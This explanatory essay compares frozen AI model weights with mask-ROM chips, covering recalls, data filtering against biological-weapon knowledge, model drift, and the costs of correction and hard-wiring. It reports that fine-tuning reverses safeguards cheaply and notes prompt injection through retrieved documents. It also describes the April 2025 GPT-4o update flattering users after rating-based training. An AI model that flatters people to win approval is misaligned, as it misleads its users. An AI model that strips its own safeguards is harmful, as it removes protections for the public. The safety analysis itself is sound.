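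Hugging Face could remove the file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this would significantly hinder many casual misusers, but motivated people could still find copies elsewhere. Companies that had built the model into their products would also keep its flaws until they chose to install a new version. HP could at least write to HP-35 buyers, whereas the developer of an open-weight model usually has no list of who has it.

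Researchers are working on ways to trace copies of released models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes methods for identifying which original model a modified copy came from, and watermarks in the weights that remain detectable after changes. These could help an investigator identify a copy that had caused harm, but they would not correct the copy.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

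Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it. A developer can prepare for this by trying to keep the model from learning the most dangerous material, so that less depends on the safeguards.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this approach with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same structure and differed mainly in which documents the team had removed from the training data.

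The filter first searched each document for 6,178 technical terms. The strict version removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.4 percent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 percent in a shorter final phase. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. Even the most elaborate filter added less than 1 percent to the training computation.

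To measure the effect, the team used questions about facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but tend to go with more dangerous knowledge. Each had four answers, so guessing would get about 25 percent right. When a model rated each answer separately, the unfiltered model scored 36.3 percent and the strictly filtered one 24.4 percent. When the four answers were shown together, the scores were 43.0 and 35.4 percent, perhaps because some wrong answers are easy to rule out without knowing the subject. Strict filtering lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, by 1.7 percentage points. A mixed version, strict in the main phase and mild in the final one, lowered it by only 0.1.

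The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text it had removed. Earlier defences, added after training, had failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens.

That is a large improvement on a very weak starting point. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone equipped to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. Their four attacks took about 17 hours on two AI chips. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text.

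Finding that text may be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues used a research dataset and test questions that had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they suggest an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. Nobody knows how good the text would need to be, so this part of the defence is hard to measure.

Filtering also has weaknesses that more thorough filtering would not fix. When the team put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. A defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects, prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a helpful passage. Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes. It can fail even for knowledge. Casper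 and colleagues cite a study that found it ineffective for gpt-oss.

### Stronger filters in 2026

Later work has made filtering more precise and more durable, mostly using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, because an ordinary page may contain a few revealing words. After token filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because the models that worry people most are far larger than these.

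Maiwald and colleagues had less hopeful results with models that predict the properties of proteins. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to three billion weights. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins and about as well as before on others. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability, at a cost of at most about $80 in computing time even for the largest model.

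Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on some of the removed medical documents in the opposite direction. Leaving out the details of their method, this changes the sign in the usual training rule:

W(new) = W(old) + η ∇L

The step makes the model worse at predicting medical text. In the largest model, with about a billion weights, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to raise its predictions to the unfiltered level, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about twenty times as many tokens, up from three times as many in the smallest model. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of the model's original training text.

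These methods make tampering harder, but not expensive for a determined group. They also make the model less useful to some honest users, such as virologists who need it to know about viruses. The developer has to choose what to filter before training begins. A developer that discovers a dangerous gap in the filter after publishing the weights is in much the same position as a TI customer who found a bug after the mask had gone into production.

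### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's GPT-4o update shows how much a developer gains from being able to change a released model, and how changes can cause harm. The company rolled out the update to ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about 500 million active users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

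The fault came from training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models partly by rating their answers and making highly rated kinds of answers more likely. For this update it added a rating based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new rating and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the main rating that had kept flattery in check.

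The standard tests and the small user trial had gone well, but some expert testers said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours. The rollback ended about five days after the first users received the faulty version.

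Supporters of frozen models can argue that the fault would never have existed if OpenAI had left GPT-4o alone. Hundreds of millions of people received a worse model without asking for it, despite careful testing. Supporters of changeable models can reply that no developer gets everything right the first time, and that OpenAI corrected a serious mistake for all its users in less than a week. HP, by contrast, took months to begin exchanging the faulty ROMs in its calculators.

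Both arguments are sound, but they concern different faults. Freezing rules out regressions, but it makes a fault in the original release much harder to fix. If the flattering version had been the first GPT-4o, OpenAI would have had no better version to return to, and freezing that release would have kept the fault indefinitely.

A different method of release would also have changed who was affected. If OpenAI had published the update as an open-weight model, people could have avoided the fault by keeping the old file, but those who had switched would have had to hear about the problem and switch back. If a manufacturer had built the new version into a chip, the weights would have stayed faulty for as long as the chip was in use. The manufacturer could still have made a repair through the system prompt, as OpenAI did on Sunday night, if it had left itself a way to update the prompt.

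### How quickly an unchanged model loses accuracy

A model can get worse at its job after release even if its weights stay the same, because the world it describes changes. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, using data from 409,307 visits to the emergency department of Perth Children's Hospital in Australia.

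Their model estimated each child's probability of being admitted, using the information that nurses record on arrival. Adding up these probabilities gives the number of beds the hospital should expect to need. If p is the probability for each patient and a is the number of patients actually admitted that day, the error is

E = |Σp − a|

The team trained the model on records from mid-2018 to mid-2019 and then simulated the next five years, using only the data that would have been available at each point. It compared a version it never retrained with nine it retrained at intervals from a week to three years.

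In 2019 the unchanged model was wrong by an average of 2.7 beds a day. By the first half of 2024 the error had reached 10.6 beds, more than a quarter of the hospital's typical 38 daily admissions. With weekly retraining, the error fell from 2.5 to 1.8 beds over the same period. Yearly retraining was significantly worse than weekly retraining over the five years, but monthly retraining was not.

Most of this decline would not have shown up in AUROC, a common measure of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who was admitted higher than a randomly chosen patient who went home, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The unchanged model's AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.799, because it still ranked patients fairly well even though its probabilities had become too low. On a typical day with 187 patients, lowering every probability by five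 percentage points would leave the ranking unchanged but make the forecast about nine beds too low.

The errors grew most after early 2022, when COVID-19 spread widely in Western Australia, so they might have grown less in a quieter period. But a similar simulation, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, also found that an unchanged model still ranked patients well while its bed forecasts got worse. The average daily error rose from 0.04 beds to 7.42. This comparison exaggerates the decline, because the first figure comes from the data the team used to train the model.

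*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems that a large healthcare organisation had put into service and left unchanged. None reliably performed as well as it had in testing. Their predicted probabilities often became unreliable before their rankings did. The decline was more closely associated with changes in which data were available, and when, than with changes in the patients. A hospital could therefore make a frozen model less accurate just by changing how its staff record information.

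Some models age slowly. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* describes models trained on data from different years between 2008 and 2017 and tested on 2018 patients in Hong Kong. The model trained on the oldest data had an AUROC of 0.852 for predicting deaths, compared with 0.878 for the model trained on the newest. That loss is small for ten years, though AUROC also changed less than the other measures in Perth. According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, Vela and colleagues found some decline in 91 percent of 128 combinations of models and datasets, but this doesn't mean that 91 percent of medical AI products will get worse.

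Freezing a model for a year might do little harm in one job and a lot in another, and the only way to tell which is to keep measuring the results. Retraining weekly would produce about 260 versions in five years, far too many for a regulator to review one by one. A change plan of the kind the FDA authorises would suit weekly retraining well, because the retraining method and the measure of success stay the same.

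### Old facts and new attacks

The information in a language model also goes out of date. Meta gives December 2023 as the cutoff for Llama 3.1's training data, so the model in Taalas's HC1 chip was already more than two years behind when Taalas announced the chip. Its training data can't cover a law passed in 2024 or a security hole discovered in 2025, and the model may confidently recommend software that experts no longer consider safe.

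The usual remedy for a frozen model's outdated knowledge is to search for recent documents and add them to the prompt. This works quite well for individual facts but less well when a whole field has changed. It also exposes the model to instructions hidden in the documents. The method relies on the model's ability to use information in its prompt, which also allowed the filtered models in the Deep Ignorance experiments to answer questions about material they had never learned. A developer that wants a frozen model to use recent documents therefore can't easily stop it from using a dangerous document that a user supplies.

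People also discover flaws after release, such as a new kind of prompt that gets around a model's refusals. Suppose that attackers find k serious flaws a year and a provider repairs each one within three days. The average number of known, unrepaired flaws at any time is

3k / 365

If people find 10 new attacks on a model each year, a product that is repaired quickly is open to an average of about 0.08 known attacks at a time. A product that nobody can repair accumulates all of them, so after five years it is open to 50. In practice the difference is smaller, because retraining a model to resist one attack may leave it open to similar ones, and some attacks stop mattering when other parts of a product change. The difference still matters for any product that attackers have a reason to target.

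AI now helps attackers find and exploit flaws faster, which raises k. If k doubles, the provider in this example has about 0.16 known flaws at a time, which it can probably manage, while the unrepairable product has 100 after five years. Faster attacks also leave less time for repairs, so a provider that used to have weeks to respond may have to act within hours.

### What users gain from a model that stays the same

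Developers often change hosted models, and they don't always tell users. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year, all under the same name. It did not proactively announce the April 2025 update because it expected the effects to be subtle, and its release notes gave too little information about the changes. A psychologist who tested "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT in June 2024 and repeated the experiment in April 2025 would have tested two different models.

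Scientists need to repeat each other's experiments, and businesses need to know that a prompt they tested in March will still work in June. A model file on their own computers makes both possible and lets them keep confidential data on site. Casper and colleagues mention that DeepSeek's release of its R1 weights also allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

Hosted models can offer some of the same stability. Several providers sell access to dated versions that they promise not to change, and a business can choose when to move to a new one. But the provider decides when to retire the old version. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a programming model that many published papers relied on. After protests, OpenAI let researchers keep using the model.

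Ordinary users can also become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many people complained. It removed the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. It could therefore bring a retired model back, but users can't run the model in the meantime.

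No company can retire an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and a product with a hard-wired model could work for decades, as some HP-35s have. A historian studying how chatbots behaved in 2025, or a laboratory checking a published result, needs an exact copy, and its unrepaired flaws hardly matter for that work. Permanence is mostly a danger in an agent that reads email and makes payments. A provider can support both uses by keeping old versions available while directing new users to the current one, although an old version with a serious flaw then needs restrictions on who can use it and for what.

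### Remedies outside the weights

A maker that can't change a model can still change the system around it, much as chip makers have used small patches to work around errors in ROM.

A filter is a separate program that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. The provider of a hosted model can update the filter within hours, without repeating every test of the model. Attackers can still find requests that the filter doesn't recognise. With an open-weight model, the filter offers almost no protection against the person running it, who can switch it off, a step Casper and colleagues describe as trivial. A filter in a household device with a hard-wired model would be harder to remove, but it could improve only if the device accepted updates and the manufacturer kept providing them.

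Revocable credentials limit what a model can do in the outside world. The payment agent in the earlier example can transfer money only because the bank has given it a digital key. If the agent makes mistakes, the bank can cancel the key, whether the model runs on a server, a laptop or a special chip. This is probably the most useful remedy for frozen agents, because it works without the cooperation of whoever holds the weights. It fails if nobody notices the mistakes in time, or if the agent's owner can get another key. It also doesn't prevent harm that requires no credentials, such as bad medical advice or help with writing malicious software.

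*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes the websites that distribute open models and the companies that build them into products as the main parties still able to check users' identities and monitor use. These websites and companies cannot see what happens on a private computer.

An expiry date would force users to replace a model before it became too old. The software that runs the weights would have to check the date, and anyone with an open-weight model can remove that check. A hard-wired chip could enforce the limit much better by running only with a recent permit signed by the manufacturer. But if the manufacturer went bankrupt, every chip would stop working when its permit ran out. Users would then lose continued access, one of the best reasons to own a frozen model, and a hospital's equipment could shut down even though nothing was wrong with it.

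A product recall works best when the maker knows who the owners are and the owners have a reason to respond. Taalas's chips are meant for data centres, so a recall might involve only a few customers. Recalling a toy or a kitchen appliance would be much harder. Most owners of a faulty HP-35 apparently never sent it back, even though the calculator was expensive. An open-weight model has no physical object to return, and a request to delete the file would mostly reach people who would not have misused it.

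All of these remedies are weaker for open weights, so the best time to find a flaw is before release. Casper and colleagues recommend staged releases, in which a developer first gives people limited access and watches what they do. For instance, it could host a model for six months and publish the weights only if no serious problems appeared. But users can't freely modify a hosted model, so the trial would reveal little about the dangers that arise once anyone can modify the weights.

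## Do the economics of the mask carry over to training runs and weight releases?

Looking for flaws before release costs money, so a developer's willingness to do it depends partly on what a flaw would cost later. For a company with a program in mask ROM, that cost was high and easy to calculate, because a mistake meant paying for another mask and throwing away the chips made from the old one. AI developers also have large fixed costs, but they pay most of them whether or not they ever freeze a model.

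### Average cost and the break-even volume

If a product has a fixed cost F, which is the same for any quantity, and a further cost c for each unit, the average cost of N units is

F/N + c

For mask ROM, F is the charge for the mask and c is the price of each chip. Cushman (1977), in *EDN's Fourth Annual Microprocessor Directory*, listed both for the Western Digital 1872, a four-bit rival of the TMS1000. Western Digital charged $1,500 for the mask, which took six weeks to make, and $8.55 per chip in quantities of 1,000. Spread over 1,000 chips, the mask added $1.50 to each, for an average cost of $10.05. In an order of 100,000, it would have added one and a half cents to each chip.

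The directory gives no mask charge for the TMS1000, but it lists a price as low as $2 for orders of 100,000. *Tiny Computers from Texas*, in The Chip Letter, says TI's earlier calculator chip had cost $20 in lots of 10,000. By 1979 TI was reportedly making tens of millions of TMS1000s a year and selling them for $2 or $3 in high volumes (EEJournal's *A History of Early Microcontrollers, Part 2*). TI could charge so little partly because it spread the cost of one chip design over all its customers, whose chips differed in a single layer.

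Texas Instruments later made customers for its TMS320 signal processors commit to a minimum yearly order as well as a program. *Submitting ROM Codes to TI* mentions this requirement and a one-time, non-refundable charge for the mask, but doesn't give the amounts.

Suppose that a chip with rewritable memory costs r, which is more than c, but needs no mask. The masked chip is cheaper if

F/N + c < r

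N > F / (r − c)

The break-even volume is the fixed cost divided by the saving per unit. The cost of writing the program doesn't affect this volume because the customer pays it with either type of chip.

In 1977, masked versions of Intel's 8048 microcontroller were due to sell for $5 in high volumes. The 8748, the same chip with erasable memory, cost $245. Cushman doesn't list Intel's mask charge, but if it matched Western Digital's $1,500, the break-even volume would be 1,500/240, or just over six chips. This is only a rough illustration, since the $5 price required a large order.

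Nobody could order as few as seven masked chips. The minimum order for General Instrument's PIC1650, another eight-bit microcontroller, was 2,500 chips at $20 each, or $50,000, about the price of 200 erasable Intel chips. For a small manufacturer, the minimum order was a much bigger obstacle than the mask charge.

### Why more expensive memory replaced mask ROM

Intel used the erasable version to win customers for the masked one. Babbage (2024) explains in *Intel's Inside* that customers could debug a program on the erasable 8748, keep using that chip if they needed only a few, and switch to masked chips for mass production. So Intel only had to make masks for programs that already worked. In its manual, Intel suggested that customers who expected changes could ship their first production units with the erasable chip.

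Erasable chips were expensive largely because they needed a ceramic package with a quartz window, through which ultraviolet light erased the program. STMicroelectronics' *Selecting Between ROM, FASTROM and OTP for a Microcontroller* describes how manufacturers also sold the same kind of chip in ordinary plastic. The plastic package had no window, so a customer could program the chip once but never erase it. Once programmed, these one-time-programmable (OTP) chips were as permanent as mask ROM, but a company could keep blank ones in stock and write the latest program into them just before assembly.

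In December 1996, a designer wrote on a mailing list that mask charges were only $3,000 to $4,000 and that a masked chip would be worthwhile if it saved $1.50 a unit on more than 20,000 units a year. At that saving, a $4,000 charge would be recovered after 2,667 chips, or about seven weeks' production at 20,000 a year. Magrane (1996), an engineer at a chip distributor, replied that he knew of no chip from Microchip, the manufacturer they were discussing, that offered such a saving. Some of his customers bought one-time-programmable (OTP) chips in quantities of 500,000, because selling sooner and reordering without another 12-week wait mattered more to them than the small difference in price.

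STMicroelectronics, a large European manufacturer, also usually took twelve weeks to supply a ROM chip, or ten if the factory started with partly finished wafers. Its 2001 paper *Selecting Between ROM, FASTROM and Flash for a Microcontroller* lists a minimum of 50,000 or 100,000 ROM chips a year, depending on the family, in orders of at least half that size. For chips with flash memory, which can be erased electrically, the minimum was 5,000 a year if the company programmed them for the customer before shipping.

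STMicroelectronics still recommended ROM for very high volumes. ROM was the cheapest type, and fewer chips failed because customers didn't have to handle and program them. But the company assumed that by the time of mass production there would be "no more need for corrections". If a customer has to correct the program once, it pays for two masks and scraps S chips, so the break-even volume becomes

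N = (2F + S c) / (r − c)

In an illustrative case, a mask costs $4,000, chips cost $2 each, and the saving is 25 cents per chip. Without corrections, the savings cover the mask after 16,000 chips. If the customer finds a mistake just after receiving an order of 25,000, the break-even volume rises to (8,000 + 50,000)/0.25, or 232,000 chips. The second mask adds only $4,000, while the scrapped stock adds $50,000. Even a one-in-five chance of such a mistake raises the expected break-even volume to about 59,000.

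Over time, flash memory became cheaper and masks became more expensive. Wong, in *PMOS Technology Kicks Flash MCU Price Below OTP*, reported that Microchip's new flash microcontrollers started at $2 and cost up to 15 percent less than comparable OTP versions. Owners could also update the program after the product was sold. Peng (2006), in *OTP firmware enhances processor flexibility*, pointed out that every change to a masked ROM meant a new charge and a delay that could last months. Peng was recommending OTP memory, so he had some reason to stress these drawbacks, but the other sources describe the same problem.

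For a more complex chip, Design & Reuse's *OTP with a ROM Conversion Option Provides Flexibility and Cost Savings* puts the cost of converting to ROM at $85,000 ($65,000 for the mask and $20,000 for engineering). Converting saves the 13 cents it costs to program each chip.

| Example | Fixed cost | Saving per chip | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 8048 in 1977, with Western Digital's mask charge | $1,500 | $240 | 7 |
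| The designer's hopes in 1996 | $4,000 | $1.50 | 2,667 |
| Conversion of a complex chip from OTP to ROM | $85,000 | $0.13 | about 654,000 |

These examples involve different kinds of chips, so the trend is only approximate. But a company expecting to sell 50,000 units would have had a strong reason to use a mask in the first case and no reason to in the third.

Mask ROM remained attractive for products with very high sales and contents that rarely changed. Video game cartridges used hundreds of millions of mask ROM chips, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a page on the history of ROM. Nintendo made more than 40 million copies of its first Super Mario Brothers game. At that volume, even an $85,000 mask would have cost about a fifth of a cent per copy.

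### Training is more like writing the program

Like a mask, a training run is expensive, and the developer pays for it before selling anything. But training produces the model's contents, whereas a mask puts finished contents into a product, so training is closer to the work of the programmers who wrote the code for the cash register.

| Cost | Program in mask ROM | Hosted model | Open-weight release | Hard-wired model |
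|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating the contents | Programming and debugging | Experiments and training | Experiments and training | Experiments and training |
| Fixing them in place | A mask | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Masks |
| Each copy | A chip for a few dollars | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | One or more large chips |
| Each use | A little electricity | Computation, which the provider pays for | Computation, which the user pays for | Electricity and a share of the hardware |

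The cost of training doesn't affect the choice between a frozen and a changeable model, for the same reason that the cost of programming didn't affect the break-even calculation. A developer has already paid for training by the time it decides whether to freeze the weights. To freeze them, it only has to stop changing the file, compute a hash and keep a copy. An ordinary weight release has no equivalent of the mask charge, so the economics of the mask don't apply to it.

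The formula F/N + c still gives the average cost of an answer sold from a hosted model, where F is the cost of developing the model, N the number of answers and c the cost of computing each one. Microprocessor companies had a similar cost structure. Tredennick (1992), in *Die Like a Man*, assumed that a processor design would sell for two years and that each chip cost $65 to make. A company that spent $30 million on a design and sold 250,000 chips had an average cost of $185 per chip. Intel could spend $100 million, sell five million chips and bring the average down to $85. A large AI developer has the same advantage over a small one, since it can spread a more expensive training run over many more users.

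Estimates of F are fairly uncertain and depend on what they include. Epoch AI, a research group, takes its figures for Anthropic from reports by the news site The Information. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, which Epoch takes to mean all computing for research and development. Its revenue was $4.5 billion and its gross margin was 40 percent, which suggests that inference cost about $2.7 billion. On these figures, training and research took about 60 percent of the computing budget and inference took about 40 percent.

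OpenAI seems to divide its computing in a similar way. According to Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable*, about 40 percent of OpenAI's computing goes to inference, and serving GPT-5 cost around $4 billion in computing while it was the main model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that OpenAI's spending on R&D computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

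Only a small part of this pays for the training runs that produce released models. AIgazine's *OpenAI spent $7B on compute in 2024, most went to experiments*, a summary of an Epoch estimate, puts the final run for GPT-4.5 at about $400 million, or 8 percent of the $5 billion. All the other released models together accounted for $80 million. The rest went to basic research, trial runs and unreleased models, which are more like a programmer's failed drafts than anything in TI's factory.

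As a model attracts more users, the fixed share of its cost falls. If Anthropic's inference had doubled in 2025 without any extra training, training would have made up 43 percent of the total instead of 60 percent. A cash register program could earn money for years without further work, but developers of language models have to recover F quickly, because they keep paying for new models and each model usually faces a better competitor within months.

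An open-weight release shifts c from the developer to users, who run the model on their own or rented computers. The developer's costs barely rise if a million more people download it. But the developer doesn't automatically earn anything from those downloads, so it has to recover the training cost another way, such as by selling a hosted version.

### What a correction costs

The cheapest ways to correct a hosted model are to change its system prompt or restore the previous version. OpenAI did both after an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, and neither required new training.

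Fine-tuning costs more, but still very little compared with the original training run. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 100 million tokens would take about 1/150,000 of the computation used to train it. A frontier developer may need a much larger correction, but even if OpenAI spent one percent of the cost of GPT-4.5's final training run on fixing a fault, that would be $4 million, less than a thousandth of its 2024 research computing budget.

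These figures leave out the staff who investigate the fault, prepare the training data and test the result. Testing could easily cost more than the fine-tuning, because the developer has to check for new problems as well as the old one. Fine-tuning also can't fully fix some faults. If a developer finds after training that it should have removed a dangerous subject from the data, the surest remedy is to filter the data and train the model again, paying for most of the final run a second time.

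Probably the biggest difference from mask ROM is that correcting a hosted model leaves no stock to scrap. In the illustrative chip example, the replacement mask cost $4,000 and the scrapped chips cost $50,000. The computers that ran a hosted model's old weights can run the corrected ones the same day.

### Does cheap correction remove the reason to test first?

Suppose that a test costs v and lowers the probability of releasing a serious fault by d. If the fault would cost the developer R to repair and H in other losses, the test pays for itself when

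v < d (R + H)

Intel took a $475 million charge for replacements and written-off stock because of the Pentium's division flaw. A test that lowered the chance of that charge by ten percentage points would have been worth up to $47.5 million, counting only the charge itself. For a hosted model that would cost $4 million to repair, the same improvement would be worth $400,000. If repair were the only expense, AI developers would have a much weaker financial reason than chip makers to verify a product before release.

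Some reduction in testing would be reasonable. If a fault does little harm and the provider can fix it within a day, users may be better off getting the model a month earlier. But a correction only prevents future harm, and can't retrieve money that an agent has sent to a criminal or make someone forget dangerous instructions. For faults like these, the low cost of repair is not a reason to test less.

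The other losses, H, can be much larger than the repair bill. According to the research firm Sacra, more than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74 percent of its revenue, which implies total revenue of about $35 billion. If a bad release drove away customers who provide one percent of that revenue, Anthropic would lose $350 million a year. A test that lowered the chance of that loss by ten percentage points would be worth $35 million, not far below the figure for Intel.

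Reputation therefore gives a developer a serious reason to test, but mainly for faults that customers can see and dislike, like the one in the Pentium. A developer may keep its customers for years if its model writes slightly insecure code, and may lose none if the model helps a stranger commit fraud. Developers that respond only to reputation will probably spend too much on preventing visible embarrassments and too little on preventing harm that customers don't notice or that falls on other people.

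Testing also delays release, and the delay can cost more than the tests. If a new model would raise revenue of $35 billion a year by 10 percent, each week of delay costs almost $70 million. Epoch AI thinks market pressure probably kept OpenAI from spending more time and computing power on GPT-5. A competitor that tests less can release first, so even a cautious company may find it hard to wait.

Liability could make developers pay for some of the harm their models cause other people. The EU's Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. Someone who suffers injury, property damage or certain other losses from defective software can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. This adds to H only if the victim can connect the loss to the model. The directive also excludes free and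 open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it may not reach every open-weight release.

TI's arrangement avoided part of this problem, because the customer who approved the program also paid the non-refundable mask charge and owned the useless chips if the program was wrong. With a language model, the developer decides how much to test, but users and third parties may suffer most of the damage.

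This mismatch is most serious for open weights. After publishing them, a developer can't correct the copies people hold, so it has the same practical reason as a TI customer to get everything right first. But unlike the customer, it owns no unsold chips and replaces no hardware, so R is close to zero. Its financial incentive to verify the model comes almost entirely from reputation and liability, and both are weaker if someone else modifies the weights before the harm occurs.

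### The price of hard-wiring a large model

Hard-wiring a model into a chip brings back the mask charge. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* gives the most detailed public cost estimate, for a system designed around OpenAI's 120-billion-weight GPT-oss. The team, mostly from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, laid out the main circuits and simulated the rest, but has not built a chip.

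The direct approach, used in the Immutable Tensor Architecture, gives every weight its own fixed circuit. Each circuit needs at least 200 transistors, and the 5-nanometre process fits about 138 million transistors on a square millimetre, so the model would cover about 176,000 square millimetres, or more than 200 of the largest chips a factory can print. Because each chip would hold different weights, each would need its own set of masks, at roughly $30 million a set, or $6 billion in total.

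The team reduced this by storing the weights in the wiring. An artificial neuron in GPT-oss multiplies each of 2,880 inputs by a weight and adds up the results, but a four-bit weight can have only 16 different values. If several inputs have the same weight a, the chip can add them first and multiply once:

a x₁ + a x₂ + a x₃ = a (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

The chip has one group of adding circuits for each possible weight, and a wire connects each input to the group for its weight. Each neuron then needs 16 multiplications instead of 2,880. The wiring encodes the model's weights, much as the pattern of transistors encoded the program in a TMS1000.

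This makes the design about 15 times denser, so it fits on 16 chips. Because the weights are only in the upper metal layers, the chips can also share 60 of their 70 masks, including the most expensive ones. This reduces the estimated mask cost from $480 million for 16 separate sets to $65 million. Wafers, packaging, testing, licences and design work add $119 million, for an initial cost of $184 million.

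To replace the weights later, the factory would make new masks for the upper layers only. The team estimates that each replacement, called a re-spin, would cost $44.3 million, including $37 million for the masks and about $7 million for producing the chips. It also estimates the initial cost for other models, from $38 million for Llama 3 with eight billion weights to $462 million for Kimi K2 with a trillion.

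The study compares eight of these systems with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips over three years. By its estimate, the eight systems would produce 4.44 times as much text and use only $190,000 worth of electricity. Nearly all their cost is therefore fixed. If the operator replaces the weights k times, the output per dollar compared with the H100s is

4.44 × 530.4 / (186.2 + 44.3 k)

where the costs are in millions of dollars.

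| System | Cost over three years | Output per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100 chips | $530.4 million | 1 |
| Hard-wired, never updated | $186.2 million | 12.65 |
| Hard-wired, two yearly updates | $274.8 million | 8.57 |
| Hard-wired, 11 quarterly updates | $673.5 million | 3.5 |

The last row applies the study's figures to more frequent updates. Yearly updates remove about a third of the advantage, and quarterly updates remove nearly three-quarters. Because the weights are permanent, any operator that wants to keep up with new models has a recurring expense.

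The comparison is much too favourable to the hard-wired design because it assumes that an H100 produces only 45 tokens a second. At that speed, the H100 cluster would cost more than $12 per million tokens, even if it ran continuously for three years. In 2025, several companies were selling output from the same model for less than $1 per million tokens. They must have been getting far more tokens from their hardware, mainly by answering many users at once. If each H100 produced 386 tokens a second, the hard-wired system with yearly updates would have no cost advantage.

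The study also doesn't make clear whether its chip costs cover all eight systems or only one. An operator with enough customers could make many more systems from the same masks, which would lower the fixed cost per token. Whether hard-wiring a large model makes sense therefore depends, as the choice of mask ROM did in 1977, on how many units can share a mask before its contents go out of date.

A company that built such a system would have the same reason as a chip maker to test first, in this case by testing the weights. The study estimates that an unplanned correction would cost $44.3 million, so a test that reduced the chance of one by ten percentage points would be worth up to $4.4 million, before counting any harm to users. The incentive would be weaker for Taalas if it is right that training costs 100 times as much as a custom chip and that a new chip takes only two months. The study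 also suggests adding low-rank adapters in future versions, which would reduce an operator's losses from faults found late.
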